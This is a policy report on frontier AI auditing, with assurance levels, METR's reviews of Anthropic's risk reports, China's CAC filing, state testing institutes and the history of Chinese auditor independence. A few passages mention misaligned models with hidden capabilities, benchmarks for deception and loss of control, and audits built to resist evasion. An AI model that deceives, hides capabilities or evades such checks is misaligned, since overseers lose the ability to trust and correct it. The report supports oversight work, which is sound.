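# Frontier AI auditing in China and other non-Western countries: political, institutional and cultural obstacles

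## What frontier AI auditing is and what it takes for granted

In frontier AI auditing, outside experts with access to confidential information check what the developers of the most capable AI systems say about safety and security. The idea comes from financial auditing, in which accountants from another firm examine a company's private books and tell the public whether its published accounts are sound. AI developers publish a good deal about the dangers of their models and the precautions they take. Outsiders can seldom verify these statements because most of the evidence stays inside the company, including test logs, unreleased models, and records of who approved a launch and why.

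*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) is the fullest proposal so far, written by a group from more than two dozen organizations, including universities, policy institutes and groups that test AI models. It gives auditors two jobs, which are to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones, so the set of companies covered changes as the technology advances.

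An audit is a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then states how far others can rely on them. It is easily confused with verification and evaluation. Verification, as Brundage and colleagues use the word, means confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing some property of a system or of the organization behind it. A university team that gives a public chatbot a set of hacking problems is doing an evaluation, which may be useful but is not an audit.

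Government licensing differs from all of these because the licensing authority decides whether a product may go on sale, as American drug regulators have done since a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. An auditor only reports what it found and how sure it is, and customers, insurers, investors or regulators decide what to do about it. An authority can also grant a license and tell the public only that it did so, whereas an audit does little for people outside the company if they never hear about it.

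Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with fewer restrictions than the public product, so an auditor who examines only the flagship model may assess it correctly and still mislead people about the company. An audit of only the public service can also mislead if the firm protects that service well but leaves the trained model itself easy to steal.

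They also want private firms and nonprofits to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that dividing oversight among institutions with different incentives stops any single one from controlling it. Governments would set minimum rules for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent audits. Their model is the PCAOB, the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies.

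### The four assurance levels

Audits vary in depth, and readers need to know how deep the audit behind a conclusion went. The proposal therefore sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The costs below are the proposal's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, tested from outside with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
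| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Part of the system's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, with its training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
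| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | In addition, tamper-evident records across the computing hardware, and sites and staff at short notice | That nobody has an evasion method or code-breaking technique unknown to the system's designers |

The levels differ in what an auditor could truthfully report. At AAL-1, it might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it could add that it had repeated the company's own tests, obtained the same results and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. It could claim to know of every large training run only at AAL-3. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company, or a state behind it, is trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took that standard from arms control and call it "treaty-grade".

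At higher levels, a reader relies less on the company's honesty and more on the auditors', and at the top level on several audit teams and on equipment. This matters for any country whose auditors outsiders distrust, because low-level audits require a lot of trust in people, and the level that requires the least does not yet exist. The paper judged AAL-1 feasible at the time of writing and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of 2026. Its guesses for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were early and late 2027, respectively, and only if heavy investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, though it concedes that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit.

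### An example from 2026

A review from October 2026 gives a fair idea of current practice. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had assessed the dangers of its own systems in its *Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Its argument has eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely.

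The evaluation group METR reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding supports the case for auditing, because readers of the public version could not have reached it.

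The terms gave Anthropic the right to veto publication and to strike out any part of the review. Anthropic struck out nothing, and METR changed no conclusions, although it adjusted some wording and improved a method after the company's comments. Even an unused veto makes a published review less reassuring, because readers cannot know how many unwelcome reviews other companies have stopped under similar contracts.

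On the AAL scale this review belongs near the bottom. Brundage and colleagues had counted METR's assessment of an earlier Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. For that one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. The October 2026 reviewers had one document and ran no tests of their own for it, which is less than AAL-1 normally involves. (Three of the proposal's authors work at METR, a reminder of how small this field is.)

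METR saw far more a few weeks later, when it received extensive internal data to study how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public saw much less of the reasoning, so readers had to take more on METR's word than in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

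### The setting the proposal assumes

Brundage and colleagues list as a limitation that much of their analysis "implicitly assumes a certain context (namely, developed, largely Western countries)". They write that extending auditing to countries such as China raises various challenges. They discuss the technical difficulty of reaching high assurance, but not the cultural and political difficulties. They also name China as the most notable country that produces many frontier systems while lagging on third-party assessment.

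Another limitation is the proposal's dependence on institutions other than auditors. It names three:

- Whistleblower protection matters because an auditor cannot easily tell what a company has left out. An employee can, and at AAL-4 the authors would pay bounties to staff who report hidden computing or theft.
- Transparency rules oblige companies to make public claims in the first place. Without them an auditor may have little of substance to verify.
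- Clear liability settles who pays when AI causes harm. It gives developers and their insurers a financial reason to care what an audit finds.

The paper treats these as work that can go on alongside auditing. That seems reasonable in a country where legislatures, courts and insurers already do similar work for other industries, but it is a larger assumption elsewhere. The preference for private auditors rests on a similar assumption. Dividing oversight between the state and private bodies limits the power of either only if the private bodies can publicly disagree with the state and stay in business.

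Brundage and colleagues do not reduce all this to a short list, but their proposal rests on five conditions.

1. The auditor is independent. The proposal asks for freedom from commercial and political influence alike, and lead auditors may hold no direct stake in the auditee, the company under audit. Payment must not depend on the result, and even that is too weak if the auditor hopes for repeat business.
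2. There is an agreed standard. An auditor who checks a company only against its own promises will pass a company that promises little.
3. The auditor has access. It needs to see enough to test the claims in question, under arrangements secure enough that the company and its government will tolerate them.
4. Bad findings have consequences. Somebody must be able to withhold a contract, refuse insurance, bring a lawsuit or impose a penalty, or the company can file the report and carry on.
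5. An audience believes the report. Skeptical outsiders are the people an audit exists to persuade, and one that convinces only the auditee and its friends has failed at its purpose.

The conditions depend on each other. For instance, whistleblowers improve access and can also expose a dishonest auditor, and an audience has little reason to believe a report whose author depends on the auditee's goodwill. The conditions are also matters of degree, and an AAL-1 audit for a corporate customer needs less of each than an AAL-4 audit for a hostile government.

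### The argument against transfer

With the conditions in hand, the pessimistic view of auditing in China can be put as a short argument:

1. Audits deserve belief only where the five conditions hold.
2. The conditions hold in Western countries.
3. The conditions fail in China.
4. Auditing will therefore not transfer from Western countries to China.

The first premise is the most secure, though it can be challenged because one condition may partly substitute for another. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can run tests on it, so the access condition becomes easier to meet for claims about the model, though not for claims about the company. Hardware that produced tamper-proof records would similarly reduce the need to trust the auditor. Most debate about China concerns the third premise, which people often treat as obvious from the political system alone. It combines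 five claims, and each could be true, false or true only for certain kinds of risk.

The second premise gets much less attention and is just as testable. Without it, the first and third would still imply that audits in China should not be trusted, but not that China is a special case or that the West has a working practice to export.

The American record in 2026 does not support the premise as it stands, for example on independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also houses some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes that disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and holds no authority over Anthropic that the company could not withdraw. The essay is a polemic, and it attacks a plan for the future. In September,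 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators access like that of employees. Still, the point about authority is hard to dispute on the terms METR had in October. METR's willingness to criticize the report counts in favor of its independence, since a captive auditor would be unlikely to call its client's evidence far from adequate.

Brundage and colleagues also found no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier systems. They noted that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy but specify little of what it must contain. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. More than a year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) discussed choices the state still had to make to implement it. Brundage and colleagues also reported that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only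 the same access to the models as ordinary customers.

Audits still have limited consequences because participation has been voluntary. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described recent American plans for outside assessment, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry schemes. The situation is changing quickly. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that AI companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. How independent these auditors are and how much force their findings have will depend on the terms.

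American evaluators cannot count on being trusted either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Using government testers instead would create a different trust problem, because a body such as CAISI, the US center that tests advanced models, can come under political pressure.

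Older industries have had the same problem, so it isn't only a result of AI auditing being new. Financial auditing has had professional rules for generations, but auditors still missed the frauds at Enron in the United States and Wirecard in Germany. Brundage and colleagues cite both cases as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after regulators had for years let Boeing certify much of its own work.

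A defender of the argument could weaken the second premise to say that the conditions may not fully hold in Western countries, but people there can notice when they fail and say so. METR published its criticism and disclosed its conflicts, an essayist attacked METR for those conflicts, and reporters covered the dispute. After Enron, Congress created the PCAOB. This version is more plausible, and it changes the questions to ask about China: who could discover that an audit was bad, who could make that public, and whether anyone would then have to act. It also makes the difference between countries one of degree, rather than a contrast between systems that work and systems that fail.

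### Three things that extension could mean

The conclusion of the argument is vague as well, because "extending auditing to China" can describe three different projects.

In the first, Chinese auditors check Chinese developers, and the readers are Chinese companies buying AI services, insurers, regulators and the public. Such an audit could be useful even if nobody in Washington believed it, and AAL-1 or AAL-2 might be enough for ordinary commercial purposes. The auditor would need independence from the developer. At least where officials have a stake in the result, it would also need some independence from the party-state, meaning the government and the Communist Party bodies that direct it.

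Using foreign auditors inside China would be a separate project. A foreign firm has less to fear from Chinese officials than a local one, although it may still fear for its staff and its license to operate. Its harder problem would be access. Brundage and colleagues observe that even in the West, export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, and the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. A government that regards its leading AI companies as strategic assets has obvious reasons to keep a rival's citizens away from the companies' internal records.

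The third project is for states to rely on each other's audits. One form is mutual recognition, in which a country accepts test or audit results produced in another. The audience is then a foreign government, which may expect to be cheated. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 may be necessary for the United States and China to cooperate on basic safety standards. They suggest that such audits may need representatives from more than one jurisdiction, and they would let several governments appoint board members to the body that oversees auditors. Technical verification methods might also help. Each government would have to believe audits of the other country's companies, and Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a review of an American company that rests on one internal document, which the company could have vetoed.

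## Who checks AI models in China now

Companies in China must complete a check called filing before they open a generative AI service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, runs it. Several state institutes and private groups also test models, and two newer rules give outside reviewers a role in personal data and research ethics. Each covers part of what a frontier AI audit would. The largest missing part is a right for outsiders to see a developer's internal records.

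### The CAC filing

A company must file if its generative AI service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase covers nearly every chatbot and image generator open to the public, though its limits are unclear. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reported from interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 that officials read it broadly and may include some products for business customers. (Bit Wise is the pen name of a contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.)

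A company that builds an app on another developer's filed model registers with the local CAC office and does not have to submit a security assessment report. Neither filing nor registration covers a model that a developer uses only in-house, because both requirements apply to services offered to the public.

By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps or features had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of November 20, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In March 2025, there were 346 filed services, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

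Companies usually complete an older algorithm filing first, which is largely a formality. The harder procedure for generative AI has six steps, according to an undated guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The company gets a filing form from the provincial office of the CAC.
2. It prepares its documents to match the form and the assessment criteria.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
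4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the service passes, the case goes up to the national CAC. If not, the office tells the company what to change, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical assessment. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails must start the filing again.

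The documents include the assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labeling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company supplies two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation switched on and one without, so testers can see the model's unfiltered answers. This access is a strength of the procedure and resembles what an AAL-1 auditor would get.

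Bit Wise found the process less orderly in practice. Some sources said provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said they only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced testing to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. If so, China already has outside examiners with official backing, but the public cannot judge their competence or independence while their names are secret. The CAC had not published its test criteria, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to come first, meaning compliance with Chinese rules on politics, values and public order.

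### The security assessment

The national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The assessor compiles at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, as well as at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. At least 90 percent of the sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement.

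As part of the assessment, the assessor samples at least a tenth of the company's records on its data sources, checks at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and interviews the manager responsible for intellectual property. An outsider with this access would learn a good deal that customers cannot.

By default, however, companies assess themselves. An early draft of the requirements let providers either assess themselves or hire a third party (Conventus Law, *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). Under the 2024 version, providers were to conduct the assessment and submit the report when they filed (AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*). The 2025 standard, which also serves as a reference for regulators and third-party assessors, calls for another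 in-house assessment after an important model update.

The standard is formally voluntary. *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy brief by 贾 on the 2024 version, pointed out that the standard's effect would depend on how regulators, developers and commercial assessors used it. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A company that wants a filing number still has good reason to follow the standard, which exists partly to support the filing.

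Companies can also pay for help with filing. For ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (March 2026), a reporter posed as a student founder and messaged sellers on the shopping site Taobao. The sellers quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full generative AI filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days, expected the CAC to take about four months to review them, and offered a full refund if the application failed.

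Those terms may suit a paperwork service, but the money-back guarantee would disqualify an auditor because it makes payment depend on the result. Even the highest quote is less than 4% of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, so it can't buy much independent testing. The vendors did not claim to offer any, and told the reporter that the startup would be responsible for improving its own model.

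### When a service fails

One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail the filing, because a company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. A company that falls short mainly faces delay. ChinaTalk put the usual review time at two to five months and estimated that a rejection could delay a launch by up to a year.

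App stores also press developers to comply. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-type apps because they lacked the licenses that earlier rules required. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) quoted its notice to developers in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. In November 2026, Apple added a page to App Store Connect where developers can submit generative AI declarations for apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

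Scholars disagree about whether the filing is mere registration or something like licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou procedure fits Sheehan's account better, since officials test the model and can send it back. The filing therefore gives the state a power that voluntary testing in the United States does not, though the public learns only that a service passed.

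### The testing institutes

The most active state tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It launched an AI safety benchmark, a standard set of tests, in 2024 and released version 2.0 in February 2026. The new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields as well as harmful content. Concordia AI, a Beijing group, noted in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these areas.

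CAICT invites companies to take its tests. In March 2026 it asked them to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicize results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects a bad result can presumably decline to register.

The tests can still produce unwelcome findings. In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, looking at the safety of the code they write. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. But CAICT has usually left model names out of its published results, so customers can seldom tell which products to avoid.

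In July 2026, a second body under the same ministry, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to help build another safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, which the centre helped draft. The recruitment notice also mentioned support for industrial compliance. Both details suggest a tool for checking compliance with existing rules, although the work had only just begun.

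Other state-backed institutes research more extreme risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also released evaluation results that AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described as building on global best practices. The laboratory has no authority over companies, but its director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired the AI safety working group of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, since March 2026. One of his deputies comes from CAICT, so people who test models now help write the standards.

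The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a government-backed research center that evaluates models. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would make it awkward for the academy to take part in joint work with Americans, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the US-China talks. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in February 2025 under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng Yi, a prominent safety researcher who has advised the United Nations, is based there.

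The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. Foreigners looking for China's equivalent of the British or American testing institute usually find CnAISDA, but the comparison is misleading. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it did not test models itself and that its exact relationship to the government was unclear, though its leaders credibly claimed official support. Several members do test models, for risks ranging from damage to the national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of that work was sometimes hard to judge.

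Concordia AI is the main non-governmental tester. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise. It runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it presents as an effort to evaluate models independently. In August 2026 AI Safety in China announced that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia's willingness to publish bad news is some evidence of independence. It also works with Shanghai AI Laboratory and belongs to the TC260 working group, which gives it influence but also relationships to protect.

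Private firms do a small amount of what Western auditors would recognize as auditing. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, says it uses the internet company NetEase to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and SenseTime has a cooperation agreement with RealAI, a safety company, according to ChinaTalk. RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has. NetEase and RealAI both helped draft the filing standard, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers that must meet it.

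| Body | Who is behind it | What it can examine | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC and its provincial offices | The party-state | Filing documents and test accounts for public services | Can withhold a filing number |
| CAICT | Industry ministry | Mainly models that companies enter for testing | None, but its certificates may help sales |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Industry ministry | A benchmark still under construction in July 2026 | None of its own |
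| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | Models it studies, with no known right to company records | None, but its director leads standards work |
| The two Beijing institutes | State-backed | No known right to company records | None |
| CnAISDA | A network of existing institutions | Nothing, since it runs no tests | None |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | No right to company records | None |
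| Hired assessors such as NetEase and RealAI | Private companies | Whatever the client agrees to show | None |

The CAC is the only body in the table that can stop a launch. CAICT, the other large state tester, has a ministry's backing but still depends on companies to sign up.

### Two rules that bring in outside reviewers

China already requires audits in a neighboring field, the protection of personal information. Under CAC measures that took effect on May 1, 2025, an organization that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must carry out a compliance audit at least once every two years. The operator of a popular chatbot could easily pass that threshold. Organizations can use their own staff or a specialist firm for the audit.

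The authorities can also order a company to hire a specialist firm. They may do so when they find serious risks to people's rights or a serious lack of safeguards, or when the company's handling of data may harm many people. They may also do so after a breach that affects at least 1 million people, or at least 100,000 if the information is sensitive. The company must send the firm's report to the authorities and fix the problems the firm finds.

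Under the measures, the same firm, including its affiliates, or the same lead auditor may not audit a company more than three times in a row. An auditor who has to leave soon has less future business to lose by being strict, and a successor may discover what it missed. The audits cover personal data, so an auditor could find that a chatbot company mishandled its users' conversations without examining whether the model could help with a cyberattack. Still, the measures show that Chinese regulators have no objection in principle to ordering a private firm to examine another company's internal practices.

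The ethics review measures of April 2026, issued by the industry ministry and nine other institutions, are closer to AI development itself. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarizes the final text. Companies, universities and research institutes must each have an ethics committee, which vets AI projects before work on them starts. These organizations may outsource the review to a third-party service center. Certain high-risk projects also need a second round of review by experts. A center can carry out either round, but not both for the same project.

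The rule against a center doing both rounds of review is sensible, because a center has little incentive to find fault with its own earlier approval. But an ethics review happens before the work begins, when there may be no model to test and no safety claim to verify. Ordinary cases also stay with the institution's own committee. CAICT plans to write supporting standards and has signaled that it may set up a service center, so it could help write the rules for a service it also sells.

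### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society analysts find what they call an expertise-authority gap in both Beijing and Washington. The people who know most about testing advanced models have little power, and the agencies with power lack the specialized skill to do the testing. The analysts use this gap to explain why talks between the two governments may stall even when both leaders want progress, but it also affects any national system for checking AI companies.

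In the United States, the expertise is mostly at CAISI, which has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI but cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The security agencies have far more influence but are less well equipped to test models, apart from the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024.

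In China, the CAC controls online content, the industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the police and intelligence ministries deal with security threats. None of them both specializes in frontier risk and has authority across all these areas. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models, but they may lack the authority to set national-security priorities. They also don't appear to have arrangements with the police and intelligence ministries for classified testing, or testers who work as closely with the labs as CAISI's do.

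China already has compulsory checks on AI models for content security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can test a chatbot's answers and keep the chatbot offline if it objects to them. The CAC's head is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, so the political interest in those answers is obvious. In 2023, the government took about three months to get from a public draft of its generative AI rules to the final text. That suggests it could build a compulsory system for frontier risks fairly quickly if its leaders wanted one, although testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or pathogens requires skills that a content regulator doesn't normally have.

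Private auditing under public supervision depends on a split between expertise and authority, so the split in China is not a fault in itself. But China has no rule in force that connects the two by obliging frontier developers to open their records to CAICT, or the CAC to act on what CAICT finds. The TC260 working group connects CAICT and the CAC on standards. AI Safety in China also reported in September 2026 that the CAC had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology, but neither the working group nor the CAC's warning gives testers the right to examine anything.

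### How close this comes to a frontier AI audit

The filing meets part of the definition of a frontier AI audit. The CAC is not the developer, and it sees documents and unfiltered output that the public does not. But officials decide whether one service may launch, based mainly on its content, and they do not report whether the company's statements about dangerous capabilities are true. A developer could have a filed chatbot and a much more capable internal model that no official has examined.

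The assessment behind the filing goes deeper, sampling training data and company records. That is closer to AAL-2 access than anything METR had for its October 2026 outside review of Anthropic. But Chinese companies usually do the assessment themselves. Having an independent firm do it would be a large step toward auditing and would need no new technology.

CAICT and Concordia AI do evaluations rather than audits. NetEase's work for Zhipu is probably the closest to frontier auditing in subject matter, because it concerns dangerous capabilities and happens before release. Like METR's work for Anthropic, it depends on the developer's invitation. The personal-information measures have the right legal form, since they make audits compulsory in certain circumstances and limit repeated use of the same auditor, but they apply to a different risk.

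Chinese developers are unlikely to close these gaps on their own. Frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, so they will tend to buy the checks that regulators demand and few others. ChinaTalk expects AI agents to test this arrangement, because keyword lists and fixed question banks do not work well on software that browses the web or makes payments on a user's behalf. It guesses that the CAC will respond by sharpening companies' liability. That would give developers their own reason to hire assessors who try hard to make the system misbehave.

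## Independence: who the auditor must be free from

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence". In China, an assessor hired to attack a developer's model would be paid by the company it might have to criticise, and officials could close it down if they disliked its findings. These two problems are easier to judge separately, because the Chinese evidence on them differs and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

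Commercial independence means independence from the company being audited. An auditor lacks it if the company can withhold the fee or give next year's contract to a more lenient auditor, or if the auditor's staff hope to work there. The proposal recommends disclosing financial ties, standardizing contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing waiting periods on people who move in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies.

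Political independence means that officials cannot decide what the auditor finds or whether its findings are disclosed. Officials seldom need to give an order, because whoever appoints the auditor's director, sets its budget or renews its license can make their wishes known without one.

An auditor can be independent of developers but not of the state, or the reverse. Shanghai AI Laboratory gets its support from the state, so it could tell Alibaba or DeepSeek that a model was dangerous without losing a customer, although it isn't fully independent commercially because it trains its own models. But if a ministry had presented the model as a national success, the laboratory would find it hard to publish the same finding. NetEase, the internet company that tests Zhipu's models before release, has the opposite problem. Officials probably have no opinion on most of its test results, but Zhipu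 does and can choose another tester.

### Can a one-party state host an independent auditor?

The case against political independence in China goes like this:

1. A politically independent auditor can publish a finding that the country's leaders dislike and carry on working.
2. It can do that only if a court, legislature, newspaper or other body outside the leaders' control would protect it.
3. In a one-party state, the leaders control all such bodies.
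4. So no auditor in a one-party state is politically independent, and nobody should believe its reports.

Most of this is hard to dispute, but the last clause goes too far. An auditor under political control can still be honest about matters on which its controllers want the truth or have no preference. Leaders in Beijing have their own reasons to find out if a developer is lying about how well it protects a powerful model from theft. They may not want the public to find out, which would make the audit less useful to outsiders but would not make its report false.

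The party-state also contains many bodies with different interests. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. The central government then sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities, and this political pressure from Beijing helped correct the data.

A more careful version of the argument is that Chinese audits cannot be trusted where the central leadership has a stake in the result. Elsewhere, audits may fail for commercial or local reasons, and central authorities may sometimes catch the failure. Chinese accounting and carbon verification offer some evidence on this, but it is biased because the state publicizes the failures it wants to punish, while an audit that went wrong on the leadership's instructions may never become public. Known scandals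 will therefore overstate the share of failures that have commercial causes.

### Accounting firms and their government sponsors

China had no independent accounting profession before the 1980s, because the state owned the enterprises and planned what they did. When market reforms created a need for auditors, the government required new accounting firms to attach to an existing government or educational institution. *Hooking‐up* (Dai, Yang and Lau, 2000) reports that the rules allowed partnerships and limited liability firms from 1993, but that most firms stayed attached. It links this arrangement to weak competition, poor service and a lack of independence. A firm might belong to the same local government as the company it was auditing, so it could lack independence from both the company and the government.

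The government then cut these ties, ending formal investment and payroll links. *Auditor-government associations and auditor independence in China* (2001) dates the start of the separation program to 1997, and other accounts put the main effort between 1998 and 2000.

Researchers have measured the results mainly by counting modified opinions, in which an auditor declines to give a company's accounts a clean report. These opinions are a rough sign of independence, since clients dislike them and an obliging auditor will avoid them. *The Impact of Improved Auditor Independence on Audit Market Concentration in China* (DeFond, Wong and Li, 2000) gives the best-known estimate, that modified opinions became about nine times as frequent after China adopted new auditing standards in the mid-1990s. Large auditors were the most likely to issue these opinions and later lost market share.

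DeFond and his coauthors called this a flight from audit quality and suggested that Chinese companies had little reason to want an independent auditor. The state had made auditors stricter, and clients responded by moving to more lenient ones. A rule about government ownership would not fix this failure of commercial independence. The new standards came before the separation, so the result does not measure the effect of the separation itself, though it is sometimes read that way.

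Two later papers studied the separation directly. *Auditor-government associations and auditor independence in China* found that non-standard opinions rose dramatically after 1997 and, after considering other explanations, attributed the rise to the program. Its explanation is that an audit firm without a sponsor has more to lose in the market if it gets an audit wrong. Gul, Sami and Zhou (2009), in *Auditor Disaffiliation Program in China and Auditor Independence*, also found more qualified opinions after auditors left their sponsors. Companies also reported less income from outside their core business, which Gul, Sami and Zhou took as a sign of less profit manipulation.

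But Gul and his coauthors found that qualified opinions also rose and non-core income also fell at companies whose auditors had never had a sponsor. Separation cannot explain the improvement at these companies. The researchers suggest that regulators were watching the whole profession more closely at the time. If so, part of the overall gain came from ending state sponsorship of auditors and part from stricter state supervision, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

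Evidence on individual auditors also suggests that supervision mattered. *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality* found that from 1995 to 2000 Chinese auditors were less likely to issue modified opinions to economically important clients. This leniency did not persist after legal and regulatory changes. The paper concluded that the changes made auditors worry more about the consequences of poor work than about losing a valuable client.

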